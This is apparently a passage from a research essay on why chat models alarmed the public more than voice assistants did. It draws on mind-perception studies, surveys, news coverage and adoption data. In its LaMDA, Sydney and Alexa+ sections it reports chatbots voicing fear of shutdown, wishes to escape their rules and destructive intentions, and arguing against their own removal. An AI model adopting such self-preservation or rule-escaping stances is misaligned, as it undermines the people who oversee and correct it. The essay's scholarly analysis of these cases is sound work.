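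On this scale, a voice assistant that turns speech into a command mainly performs recognition. Chat models could count as either recommendation or decision-making. In early 2023 they mostly gave answers and advice, which resembles recommendation. Recommendation scored no higher than recognition for loans and hardly higher for hiring, so that classification would predict little extra alarm. But chat models also generate content, which Kieslich and colleagues counted as part of decision-making, the most threatening function, because a system that generates something acts on its own.

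None of the questions covered machines that write, so the scores cannot show which placement is right. To find out, researchers would need to add questions about generating text and ask the same people to rate a voice assistant, a chat model and a program that decides on loans.

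## Signs of goals, feelings and independent action

People in the German survey found decision-making the most threatening thing a machine could do, which suggests that they mind a machine acting on its own judgement. Some chat models also seemed to have wishes, because they produced sentences about longing for freedom or fearing being switched off. These signs of an apparent will, called agency cues, might explain why chat models caused more alarm than voice assistants, which had names, voices and jokes but hardly ever seemed to want anything.

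### How people perceive minds

Mind perception means attributing mental abilities to something, whether or not it has them. The standard account comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which drew on 2,399 online surveys completed by 2,040 people. In each survey, respondents compared 78 pairs of characters drawn from a set of 13, including a baby, a grown woman, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered either one mental ability, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more.

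Factor analysis reduced 18 mental abilities to two dimensions. Experience, the capacity to feel, accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and covered 11 abilities, among them hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, accounted for another 8% and covered seven, including self-control, memory and thought. Ratings on the two dimensions could differ widely for the same being. Respondents credited God, for example, with a great deal of agency but little experience.

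Agency and experience also correlated with different moral judgements. When respondents said which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they said which character would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Agency therefore seems to matter more when people judge harm a machine might cause, and experience when they judge harm done to it.

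### Why feeling makes a machine eerie

The uncanny valley is the idea that robots become unnerving when they look almost, but not quite, human. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that such robots unnerve people because their appearance suggests they can feel. In three small experiments, participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

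| Subject | Version | Average unease |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on film | Wiring visible from behind | 1.32 |
| | Humanlike face visible | 1.77 |
| Supercomputer | Ordinary but very powerful | 1.22 |
| | Able to plan and act independently | 1.36 |
| | Able to feel | 3.27 |
| Man | Normal | 1.88 |
| | Unable to plan | 1.98 |
| | Unable to feel | 2.88 |

People who saw the robot's face credited the robot with modestly more feeling than people who saw its wiring, but with no more ability to plan. Those who perceived more feeling also tended to be more uneasy.

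The supercomputer is a closer parallel to a chat model, because the 45 participants only read a description of it. They were much more uneasy about a machine that could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions" than about one that had self-control and could plan ahead. Gray and Wegner wrote that a sophisticated chatbot conveying emotions might also be unnerving.

These results came from groups of about 15 people, so they needed repeating, and later evidence is mixed. *Mind reading machines* summarises studies in which people were less willing to accept machines that could feel than machines that could plan, and often found the feeling ones eerier. But Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, cite an analysis of many experiments which found that describing a machine as having feelings made a negligible difference once people could also see it. In *Ascribing consciousness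 to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) describe another study in which people felt less eeriness when the mind they perceived was more typically human. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that familiarity could remove the eeriness entirely.

### The Corion experiments

People can find a doll creepy without thinking it dangerous, so eeriness differs from fear of harm. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) measured perceived harm directly in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They also separated autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), which stories about AI usually combine.

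Three pilot studies with 374 US adults examined what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to ordinary people. Participants defined both terms, ranked the abilities that belong to each and tried out draft descriptions. They associated autonomy with independence and making one's own choices, and sentience with feeling and awareness. They associated free will with both, an early sign that people do not keep the two ideas separate.

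The main experiments, with 2,702 US adults, concerned Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that did calculations, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information. Participants read seven statements about it and a short story in which a cool breeze lowered the temperature of a room:

- The autonomous Corion switched itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead.
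- The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation.
- The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and remained content for a long time.
- The non-sentient Corion felt nothing.

All participants also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. The researchers measured perceived harm by averaging agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with three statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Three more statements measured support for bans on advanced AI.

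| Experiment | People | What varied | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Autonomy raised it | No effect |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Sentience raised it | Sentience raised it |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Only autonomy raised it | Sentience lowered it |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both | Only autonomy raised it | No effect |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but not by much. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and in the first experiment it was 0.28, or about half a point on the seven-point scale. For the third and fourth experiments, an approximate value follows from the published F statistic and its degrees of freedom:

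d ≈ 2√(F/df)

This gives 2√(10.44/737) ≈ 0.24 for the third and 2√(4.10/1447) ≈ 0.11 for the fourth. The effect was smallest in the largest sample, where it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

Several of the researchers' predictions failed:

- They expected sentience to make AI seem more threatening, but it did so only in the second experiment.
- They expected a Corion with both properties to produce the most perceived threat. In the third experiment it produced more than a Corion with neither or with sentience alone, but not significantly more than one with autonomy alone. In the fourth, the groups did not differ significantly.
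- They expected a Corion with neither property to produce the least perceived threat, and neither experiment confirmed this.
- They expected both properties together to produce the most moral concern for AI, which the third experiment supported only in part and the fourth did not support.

Autonomy also never increased support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI tended to favour them. A description of one machine may change how dangerous AI seems to people without changing what they want governments to do about it.

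In the second experiment, people who read about a sentient Corion rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale, even though the descriptions didn't mention autonomy. They may have assumed that a machine with feelings would act on them, which could help explain why sentience once seemed threatening. In the later experiments, participants read descriptions that specified whether Corion could act for itself, and sentience no longer affected perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that news about AI after ChatGPT's release could have changed reactions between the experiments.

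These results are compatible with Gray and Wegner's. Their supercomputer could plan and act but had no stated goals of its own, whereas the autonomous Corion abandoned its work for something it preferred. People may stay calm about a competent machine but worry about one that seems to have a will of its own. They may also find a machine that seems to have feelings eerie without thinking it dangerous.

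### LaMDA and Blake Lemoine

In June 2022 LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a Google chat model that the public could not use, became world news because of what it had written about itself. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who was testing it for bias, came to believe that it was sentient. On 11 June he published *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), an interview that he and a colleague had assembled from several sessions. In it he wrote that they had edited some of their own questions but none of the replies.

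LaMDA's replies included claims that it felt joy, loneliness and anger and had a soul. One reply read "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person". Others described "a very deep fear of being turned off", which would be "exactly like death", and a wish not to be "an expendable tool".

The interview was poor evidence of sentience. Lemoine raised the topic by saying he assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked whether that was true. A program trained to continue conversations in a plausible way was likely to agree. LaMDA's answers also listed time with friends and family among its pleasures, although it had neither. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) records that Lemoine later said his opinions about LaMDA's personhood and sentience rested on his religious beliefs.

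NPR (2022) called the post an instant viral sensation, and within four days it had reached European audiences through Euronews (2022) and DW's *Google's 'sentient' AI* (2022). DW reported that Lemoine had compared LaMDA's abilities to those of a child of seven or eight. Google put Lemoine on paid leave, then fired him on 22 July for breaching confidentiality, according to The Stanford Daily's *Is Google's AI sentient?* (2022), which quoted experts dismissing the story as "pure clickbait".

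Most of the coverage was about whether Lemoine was right. Fortune (2022) quoted Miles Brundage of OpenAI, who called the engineer's belief "a wake-up call" about how readily some people confuse intelligence, creativity and consciousness. But four months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written that large language models might be "slightly conscious".

The British public seemed unlikely to agree with Lemoine. *Is there anybody in there?* (Spencer, 2022) reported a YouGov survey published that week in which 5% of respondents thought robots would one day have a soul and 75% disagreed. Only 17% thought people would one day have to extend human rights to robots.

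LaMDA is the best available test of how signs of agency alone affect public concern, because people could read its sentences but could not use it. Between Pew's surveys of late 2021 and December 2022, its apparent fear of death was widely reported and then dropped out of the news, but general concern about AI stayed flat.

This test has limits. Google and many outside experts had rejected Lemoine's claim, so readers had good reason to see it as one man's mistake. The requests in LaMDA's text were also mainly for respect and protection, which concern how people should treat a machine more than what it might do to them.

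### Bing's Sydney

Eight months later, Microsoft's new Bing produced much more hostile text. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had seen screenshots from people testing its limits. On the evening of 14 February 2023, he tested them himself in a conversation that lasted about two hours. The transcript came to roughly 10,000 words, according to The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023).

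Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a hidden part of the personality. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free of its rules, powerful and alive, and described destructive acts such as hacking computers and spreading misinformation. It also gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the project, and told Roose it loved him. When Roose said he was married, it insisted that he and his spouse did not love each other.

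Other testers got odd replies from Bing without asking about a hidden self. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing kept giving the year as 2022, and that people who corrected it got replies telling them to change their attitude.

The New York Times put Roose's story on its front page. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that similar behaviour had attracted little notice months earlier, when Microsoft was testing a chatbot called Sydney with some users. The title quotes one of Sydney's earlier messages. Hostile text alone was evidently not enough to cause public alarm. By February 2023, ChatGPT had made chatbots a major subject, and Roose had a large readership.

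Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, admitted that he had pushed the chatbot, Sydney, hard. He still worried that such systems would learn to persuade people to do harm and might eventually carry out dangerous acts themselves. This is a clear example of signal value, since Sydney had injured nobody and Roose feared what later systems might do.

The transcript also disturbed people who had not been following AI. The novelist Mary Gaitskill had seen no reason to talk to a chatbot, or to read about anyone doing so, until she came across this exchange. It affected her because the program dropped its helpful-assistant manner and expressed desires.

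Within days, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges because the strangest replies tended to come late in long ones. The limit made such replies rarer, but people could not learn from the shorter conversations what the underlying model might do without it.

Sydney's text was about escaping control, so the Corion experiments suggest that it should have seemed more threatening than LaMDA's. The polls can't confirm this because the months when concern jumped included the Bing conversations, the release of GPT-4 and much of ChatGPT's growth.

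### Whether more people came to see a mind in AI

The AIMS survey found that Americans' sense of threat from AI rose between 2021 and 2023, but the share who believed that some AI was already sentient did not change significantly. That share was about one in five in 2023, after both LaMDA and Sydney had been in the news. If apparent minds had caused the alarm, it should have grown too. Most of those who became more worried evidently did so without deciding that machines could feel.

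People could have come to believe that machines have goals without believing that they have feelings. Anthis and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 AIMS supplement, rating large language models from 0 to 100, gave them an average of 44.1 for seeking power and 42.8 for having their own motivations. Both scores are below the middle of the scale, but they are surprisingly high for programs that most experts would have described as predicting text.

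The scores are hard to interpret. An average near the middle can come from many unsure respondents or from two groups with opposite views. It's also unclear whether respondents would have rated Alexa any lower, so the scores can't show that chat models seemed more wilful than voice assistants.

Comments on the discussion site Reddit suggest that talk about AI consciousness often included more practical fears. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) sorted comments by topic and found that those on AI's consciousness and intelligence were among the more negative. The negative topics included concerns about regulation, false answers and job losses, and security and privacy came up throughout. Reddit users aren't representative of the public, and counting negative words doesn't show whether a writer is afraid of a machine's mind or annoyed by its mistakes.

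### Why names, voices and jokes caused little fear

Voice assistants had a more human manner than ChatGPT but caused less alarm, so a human manner alone does not seem enough to frighten people. Alexa and Siri had human names and human-sounding voices, and they told jokes. ChatGPT at its launch had a technical name and no voice, and it usually denied having feelings when asked.

Outward likeness to humans can make people see more mind in a machine. Guingrich and Graziano describe an experiment in which 134 people encountered either a text chatbot or a robot with a woman's face. People credited the robot with more mental ability, even when the researchers had described its software as simple. On that measure, a speaking assistant should have seemed to have more of a mind than a text chatbot.

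But people may treat a machine as if it had a mind without believing that it does. In another study from the same review, 469 people each read about one of four characters named Ray, three of them artificial. Many explained the humanlike machines' behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions, but these explanations did not match their answers when the researcher asked directly whether Ray had a mind. Similarly, someone can thank Alexa or consider it part of the family without believing that it has a mind.

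The assistants' personality also clearly came from people, since users knew that someone had written the jokes. Even Siri's mock refusal to open the pod bay doors was a film quotation, and Siri continued to follow commands. An assistant normally did nothing until it detected its wake word.

Alexa's laugh was an ordinary joke when users asked for it, and became eerie only when Alexa seemed to laugh unprompted in 2018. This supports a distinction between acting like a human and seeming to have a will.

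Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay caused a scandal in March 2016 by posting abuse on Twitter, and the company withdrew it after 16 hours. Microsoft blamed users who had set out to corrupt it, which made Tay look like a badly protected product that people had misused. The episode led to little fear of chatbots in general. Blaming users was harder with Sydney, because it had also quarrelled with people who only wanted to know the date or a film time.

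Apparent will therefore seems to alarm people more than a human manner does, and the controlled Corion experiments support this. But it can't be the main reason for the alarm about chat models, because ChatGPT, the most widely used, acted only when instructed and rarely expressed wishes, while LaMDA expressed many and had no measurable effect on general concern. Sydney probably made an existing worry more vivid by giving people an example of what an AI with its own aims might sound like.

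### Newer systems that confide or act unasked

Some recent research tests how people react when a chatbot volunteers feelings during a conversation, which descriptions of imaginary machines cannot do. In November 2025, Jang and colleagues had 193 Korean university students complete a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure, shown either as a photograph of a woman or as a faceless device. In different versions, Cure stated facts about a problem such as academic stress, retold someone else's painful experience, or described the experience and the hurt as its own.

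When Cure had no photograph, students felt closest to the counsellor when it retold another person's experience. Average closeness rose from 3.25 out of 7 with plain facts to 4.21 with the retold experience, then fell when Cure described the pain as its own. When Cure had a photograph, closeness generally increased as it revealed more. Students did not consider the deeper confessions more inappropriate, so inappropriateness does not explain the drop.

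This suggests that claims of feeling put people off most when a system clearly looks like a machine, as a text-only chat model does. The finding needs to be replicated, because the researchers removed 21 suspicious responses from the group that produced the peak. They measured closeness and trust, and a student could feel less close to Cure without feeling threatened.

Other systems now carry out many steps without asking, including the web-browsing agents and Waymo driverless cars that Pauketat and colleagues mention. Corion is only a rough guide to how people will react to them. It chose a new goal for itself, whereas a browser agent that books a flight pursues its user's goal after the user starts it. If people feel threatened by apparent will, such an agent should worry them mainly when it departs from what they asked for.

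Systems of this kind became much more common after 2023, but overall concern in Pew's surveys stayed level, so greater independence has not produced a second jump in concern like the one in early 2023.

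## Free public access and the spread of ChatGPT

LaMDA had no measurable effect on general concern in 2022, when the public could read its output but not use it. Anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT, so public access may explain the difference in concern. OpenAI's products are a closer comparison, because developers had used models with much of ChatGPT's ability well before the public could.

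### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and released InstructGPT, a version tuned to follow instructions, in January 2022. It offered both through an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers build a model into their own software. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who helped make ChatGPT, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who also worked on ChatGPT, said that standard tests found no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and the earlier models.

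GPT-3 was publicly known by September 2020, when the Guardian published an essay written by the program under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Pew's surveys of concern about AI began in 2021, so they don't measure how people reacted at the time. But concern hardly changed between the November 2021 and December 2022 surveys, and InstructGPT came out between the two.

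Several things changed on 30 November 2022:

- ChatGPT was free, whereas developers paid for GPT-3 according to how much text they processed.
- People needed only a web page and an account. OpenAI had kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, and even after that it aimed the product at developers.
- Users could ask a question, object to the answer and ask again, as in a conversation.
- The results were easy to share. Schulman recalled his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the days after the release.

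According to Neuron Makers, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with only a blog post and a page where anyone could sign up, and held no press tour or stage demonstration. Apple and Google had introduced their assistants with far more ceremony, so OpenAI's own publicity is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT caused more alarm.

The model had also changed, which complicates the comparison. OpenAI had added conversations to the training data, and Liam Fedus, one of the scientists, told Heaven that this had "a big positive impact". Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at inferring what a user wanted. Its trainers also favoured answers that asked for clarification of unclear requests, and answers that made clear the user was talking to an AI system. Standard tests set fixed tasks, so they may not measure how useful a model is to an ordinary person. For someone with no practice in writing prompts, ChatGPT was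 both more capable than GPT-3 and easier to access.

An earlier chatbot suggests that this improvement mattered. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, which also ran on a large language model, on a free web page for people in the United States. It attracted some mockery and complaints about offensive replies. Its conversation was poor, and free access and a chat format were not enough to draw an audience anywhere near the size of ChatGPT's.

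ChatGPT's popularity surprised the people who built it. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the team hadn't thought of the chatbot as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use. Leike said the team did not understand why it was so popular.

### How fast ChatGPT spread

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT reached a million users in as little as five days. The best-known figure, 100 million monthly users by January 2023, is an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) explains that UBS cited data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT averaged about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level.

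Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* repeats the figure of 100 million but credits it to UBS, which had relied partly on Similarweb's own data, so the two sources are not fully independent. Visitor estimates may also count someone twice if they use both a phone and a computer. ChatGPT grew very fast, but nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how many people were using it.

ChatGPT's growth was uneven. Traffic to its website fell by 9.7% in June 2023, according to a preliminary Similarweb estimate in Fortune (2023). By that November, OpenAI was reporting 100 million users a week, according to a Bloomberg article in Financial Advisor. Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use, but the figure came from OpenAI itself, which had an obvious interest in reporting a large number.

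These figures help explain why Pew found no rise in concern in mid-December 2022. If the January average was more than double December's, ChatGPT had fewer than 6.5 million daily visitors worldwide in December. Few of Pew's American respondents could have tried it by then. The survey therefore shows that the release itself did not cause alarm, but it came too early to measure the effect of mass use.

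Access also changed what people thought AI was. Companies had used AI for years to recommend products or detect harmful posts, and the Bloomberg article argues that with ChatGPT, AI became the product itself. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that people at business events in 2022 used to ask what artificial intelligence was. A year later, the people Luccioni met worried that it would take over the world. This fits the American polls, in which concern rose over the same period, although business audiences are not the general public.

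### Ability and access together

The cases fall into four groups, according to how much a system could do and how many people could use it.

| | Few people could use it | Many people could use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ability** | Early research programs such as ELIZA: curiosity and some debate | Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant: worry mainly about recordings |
| **High ability** | GPT-3 and InstructGPT: little public alarm | ChatGPT: public alarm within months |

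The public became alarmed only when a system was both highly capable and widely available. Voice assistants had tens of millions of American users and caused little alarm, so wide access to a machine that answers questions is not enough to frighten people. High ability was not enough either while access was mostly limited to developers, as with GPT-3, which could write a newspaper essay. LaMDA fits the same pattern as GPT-3, even though some of its output seemed to express a fear of death.

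The table can't show how much each feature contributed, because each cell has only a few cases and they come from different decades. "Ability" also combines fluency with generality, and ChatGPT brought both to the public at once. Wide access lets people try a system and also makes others more likely to hear about it, and these two effects are hard to separate. An editor has more reason to run a story about a program that readers can try right away than about one that only developers use.

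A better test would be to give the public a fluent, general system in a form they already found harmless. Technology companies have since done roughly that by rebuilding their voice assistants on large language models.

### Language models in familiar devices

Amazon announced Alexa+ in early 2025. According to *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, the new system passes each request to whichever of several language models suits it best, rather than matching it to a fixed list of commands. The models include Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Alexa+ can also act as an agent, making purchases and booking tables. Amazon describes talking to it as "more like engaging with an insightful friend", and lets customers choose a personality, such as "Chill" or "Sassy".

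Alexa+ therefore has most of the features that might have made chat models alarming, and it works on speakers people already had at home. It has also spread widely. By October 2026 it was free to all Amazon Prime subscribers, who could use it on Amazon's devices, in an app or on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*).

It is harder to tell how many people talk to Alexa+. Amazon (2026) told investors in July that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "new Alexa experiences", a phrase that could cover several products. One of them is Alexa for Shopping, which combines Alexa+ with Amazon's earlier shopping chatbot, Rufus. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* that more than 400 million customers used it in a year. Many of them were probably shopping in Amazon's store rather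 than talking to a speaker.

People who complain about Alexa+ mostly find it annoying. When Amazon began upgrading Prime members automatically, some objected that they hadn't been asked. TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* describes complaints about broken functions and too many advertisements, and quotes a user who wrote "I don't want an assistant with attitude". Consumer Reports called Alexa+ a big step forward, especially for controlling a smart home, but its reviewer sometimes encountered the strange glitches common in chatbots.

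A few complaints described something close to an agency cue. Customers could return to the old assistant by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, some said the command did not work, and a handful said the assistant responded by defending the upgrade. These customers seem to have taken this as pushy marketing and were annoyed with Amazon, although in a film, a machine that argued against its own removal would be a sign of danger.

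A reviewer for Fortune (2025) had a similar experience with Alexa+. It told the reviewer to fix a fault by unplugging the speaker and plugging it back in, and when the reviewer expressed surprise, it replied, in effect, that this was the reviewer's problem. The reviewer found the exchange "a bit off-putting, though mildly amusing". Two years earlier, Sydney's hostile replies had made the front page of the New York Times. Rudeness from a machine was no longer news by 2025, but Sydney's replies were much more extreme, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of how far attitudes had changed.

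Google's speakers and cameras have had a similar reception. Storyboard18 reports complaints that features built on Gemini, Google's language model, gave inaccurate alerts and misidentified events in the home.

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, arrived last, on 14 September 2026. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) had introduced it in June as an entirely new version of Siri. Apple used Google's Gemini models to help train it, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Reviewers of test versions judged it as a long-delayed product. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, found it "practical but plain", while Christoffel (2026) was delighted with it in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*. Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union over a dispute about competition law, which limited the launch's reach.

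Concern in Pew's surveys stayed level between 2025 and June 2026, while Alexa+ reached most of its customers. (Siri AI came out after the June survey.) According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a third of Americans had a smart speaker in February 2026, about the same share as in 2022. The Alexa+ upgrade does not seem to have driven many owners away or attracted many new ones.

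Cohen's *64% of Americans Don't Trust Their AI Assistants* reports 2026 survey results from Reviews.org, a consumer website, that cast doubt on the idea that a familiar device mutes concern. The share of people with concerns was 65% for Alexa and for Gemini, 64% for ChatGPT and 63% for Siri. If familiar names and devices still reassured people, concern should have been clearly lower for Alexa and Siri than for ChatGPT. But respondents could easily have been thinking of personal data, which had worried people about Alexa for years, so the figures don't show that people now fear Alexa in the way that some fear advanced AI.

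How people use the devices may matter more than what they look like. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 YouGov survey found people had barely changed what they asked assistants to do, and 59% used them to check the weather. Apple had not yet rebuilt Siri, so many respondents were still using the older kind of assistant. PYMNTS's *Amazon Says Rufus Gives It an Edge in Agentic Commerce Race* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has since said customers with Alexa+ talk to Alexa twice as much. Still, someone who asks a language model only for the weather will learn little about what else it can do.

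The calm reception of Alexa+ in 2025 may have been due as much to people being used to ChatGPT as to their being used to smart speakers. By then people had known about chat models for more than two years, and most of those who would be alarmed by them already were. Telling the two explanations apart would have required a company to put a language model in a smart speaker before ChatGPT came out.

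### Whether use calms people

In Gallup's 2025 survey, daily users of generative AI were 36 percentage points more likely than people who never used it to see AI as just another technological advance. Among all adults, 49% held that view and 49% saw AI as a new kind of threat.

This gap has two possible explanations. Using a chat model may reassure people because they find out that it is helpful and makes mistakes, an effect voice assistants also seem to have had. Or people who were already relaxed about AI may be more willing to use it. Gallup favours the first explanation and suggests that acceptance may grow as use expands. But it surveyed people only once, so its data can't show whether use or acceptance came first.

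Other results from the same survey support the second reading. Nearly two-thirds of adults (64%) said they would resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, so attitudes affect use. Optimism about AI also differed by about 20 points between people who used smart devices, such as robotic vacuum cleaners and fitness trackers, and people who did not. People can't learn much about whether AI threatens humanity from using these devices, so the gap probably reflects the kind of person who buys new technology. The same could be true of much of the gap for generative AI.

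Age provides another check. Of adults under 30, 43% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 19% of the oldest group. If use itself accounted for the whole 36-point gap, young adults should have been calmer by roughly

(0.43 − 0.19) × 36 ≈ 9 points.

Gallup instead found that views differed little by age. The calculation is rough because it treats weekly users like daily ones, and because young people may have had other reasons to worry, such as finding work, that cancelled out any reassurance.

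Use has since grown enough to test Gallup's prediction. Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, although it changed the question between surveys. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, shows that the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. If the full 36-point gap in Gallup's data applied to new users, a 16-point rise in use would have made about 6% of adults calmer (0.16 × 36). Yet concern among adults overall hardly changed between 2024 and 2026.

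Concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30, who use generative AI most, so using it did not reassure them enough to stop the rise. Use may still have reassured some of them while something else, perhaps the job market, worried them more.

The relationship between use and trust also varies by country. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that Americans are growing more negative about AI even as they find more reasons to use it. In Japan, the share of people using ChatGPT rose by 15.5 points in a year, as did the share using Gemini, and trust also rose. The report finds distrust almost entirely in English-speaking developed countries. If use alone calmed people, growing use should have had a similar effect in both countries. Differences in national news, politics or working life could explain why it did not, and could also affect who starts using AI.

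On balance, the second reading explains more of the gap. Trying a chat model probably reassures people somewhat, since they see its mistakes, but these surveys give little reason to think the effect is large or lasting.

### Worry among people who had not used chat models

Most Americans who became concerned in 2023 had probably never used a chat model. Only a third of adults said in the summer of 2024 that they had ever used one, and the share must have been lower a year earlier, when 52% of adults were concerned. Even if that entire third had been concerned in 2023, at least 19% of adults would have been concerned without ever having used a chat model. The figure was almost certainly much higher, because users tend to be less worried than other people.

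People who had not tried ChatGPT could still see its answers in screenshots. Users posted the answers that were impressive, funny or disturbing and left out the dull ones. OpenAI's staff told Heaven that they had looked through some of the worst examples people had found, a number of which had gone viral. A regular user would see such an answer among many ordinary ones, but someone else might never see any others.

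*ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 368,359 tweets about ChatGPT from 13 February to 4 June 2023, within the period when American concern jumped. It found five main topics, two of them critical. One covered issues that AI ethics scholars had long discussed, such as fairness and transparency, and the other was about ChatGPT's ability to generate content. The remaining three dealt with what the program could do and how to use it. People on Twitter were therefore sharing practical uses as well as worries, but since they are not typical of the public, the study can't show what non-users took from either.

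In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, people who had heard more about AI were not noticeably more worried about its threat to human existence, which suggests that hearing about chat models was not enough to cause alarm. The poll came before Sydney, GPT-4 and the other events of that spring, however, so what people heard later may have been more frightening.

The age pattern in Pew's surveys fits this explanation better. Concern rose at least as much among older people as among young adults in early 2023, although older people were much less likely to use generative AI, at least by the time of Gallup's survey. Whatever alarmed them must therefore have reached people who had never used ChatGPT.

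## How news coverage of AI changed

News coverage could have spread alarm about chat models to people who had never used one. It could also help explain why voice assistants raised little alarm, if the press covered AI differently when Siri and Alexa were new.

### Coverage in the years of the voice assistant

From 1986 to 2016, the New York Times published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* by searching more than 3 million of the newspaper's articles and paying workers to read over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. The workers marked how optimistic each paragraph was and which hopes and fears it expressed. Coverage of AI was at its lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009.

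The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Between 2010 and 2015, "doomsday" and "driverless vehicles" were among the newspaper's keywords most closely linked with AI. But the fear was still rare, with only 231 mentions in 30 years.

Coverage grew again in the mid-2010s. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found 2,485 articles that mentioned AI in five US newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, most of them from 2016 or later. In the sample of 399 articles they analysed, 35% were mainly about business and the economy, and 12% were mainly about politics and policy. About 65% cited someone from a company, and 29% cited a scientist.

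In the same sample, 53% of articles mentioned a benefit of AI and 48% a risk. The risks mentioned most often were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. Articles that mentioned a threat to human existence tended to give few details. *From Skynet to Siri*, a smaller analysis of AI coverage in three newspapers and on a cable news network, also found mostly positive portrayals.

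The tone became less favourable towards the end of the decade. Chuan and colleagues found that the share of articles discussing ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) analysed 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, and also found that coverage became more critical over time. But mentions of risk fell in 2020 and 2021, according to later research by Nguyen summarised in *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024).

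These studies are an imperfect guide to coverage of voice assistants because Fast and Horvitz, Chuan and colleagues, and Nguyen and Hekman all searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence". They would have missed a review of the Echo or a story about Siri's mistakes that didn't use those terms. They do show that people who were getting used to assistants could read news that presented AI mainly as a promising business, with some problems that companies and regulators might fix.

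### Six months before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed study of what changed. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release by 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites. Eight of the sites were based in the United States, five in Britain and five in India. The researchers excluded subscription-only sites, including the New York Times, on which earlier studies had relied heavily.

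Their method, frame semantics, treats certain words as signs of a type of situation, or frame, in which people and things have set roles. One of their examples is the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" Here "warning" signals the frame Warning, the artists are the Speaker, and the words after "warning" are the Topic. A program labelled all 49,120 sentences about AI this way. The researchers then counted how often frames related to danger, such as Warning, Attack and Theft, appeared.

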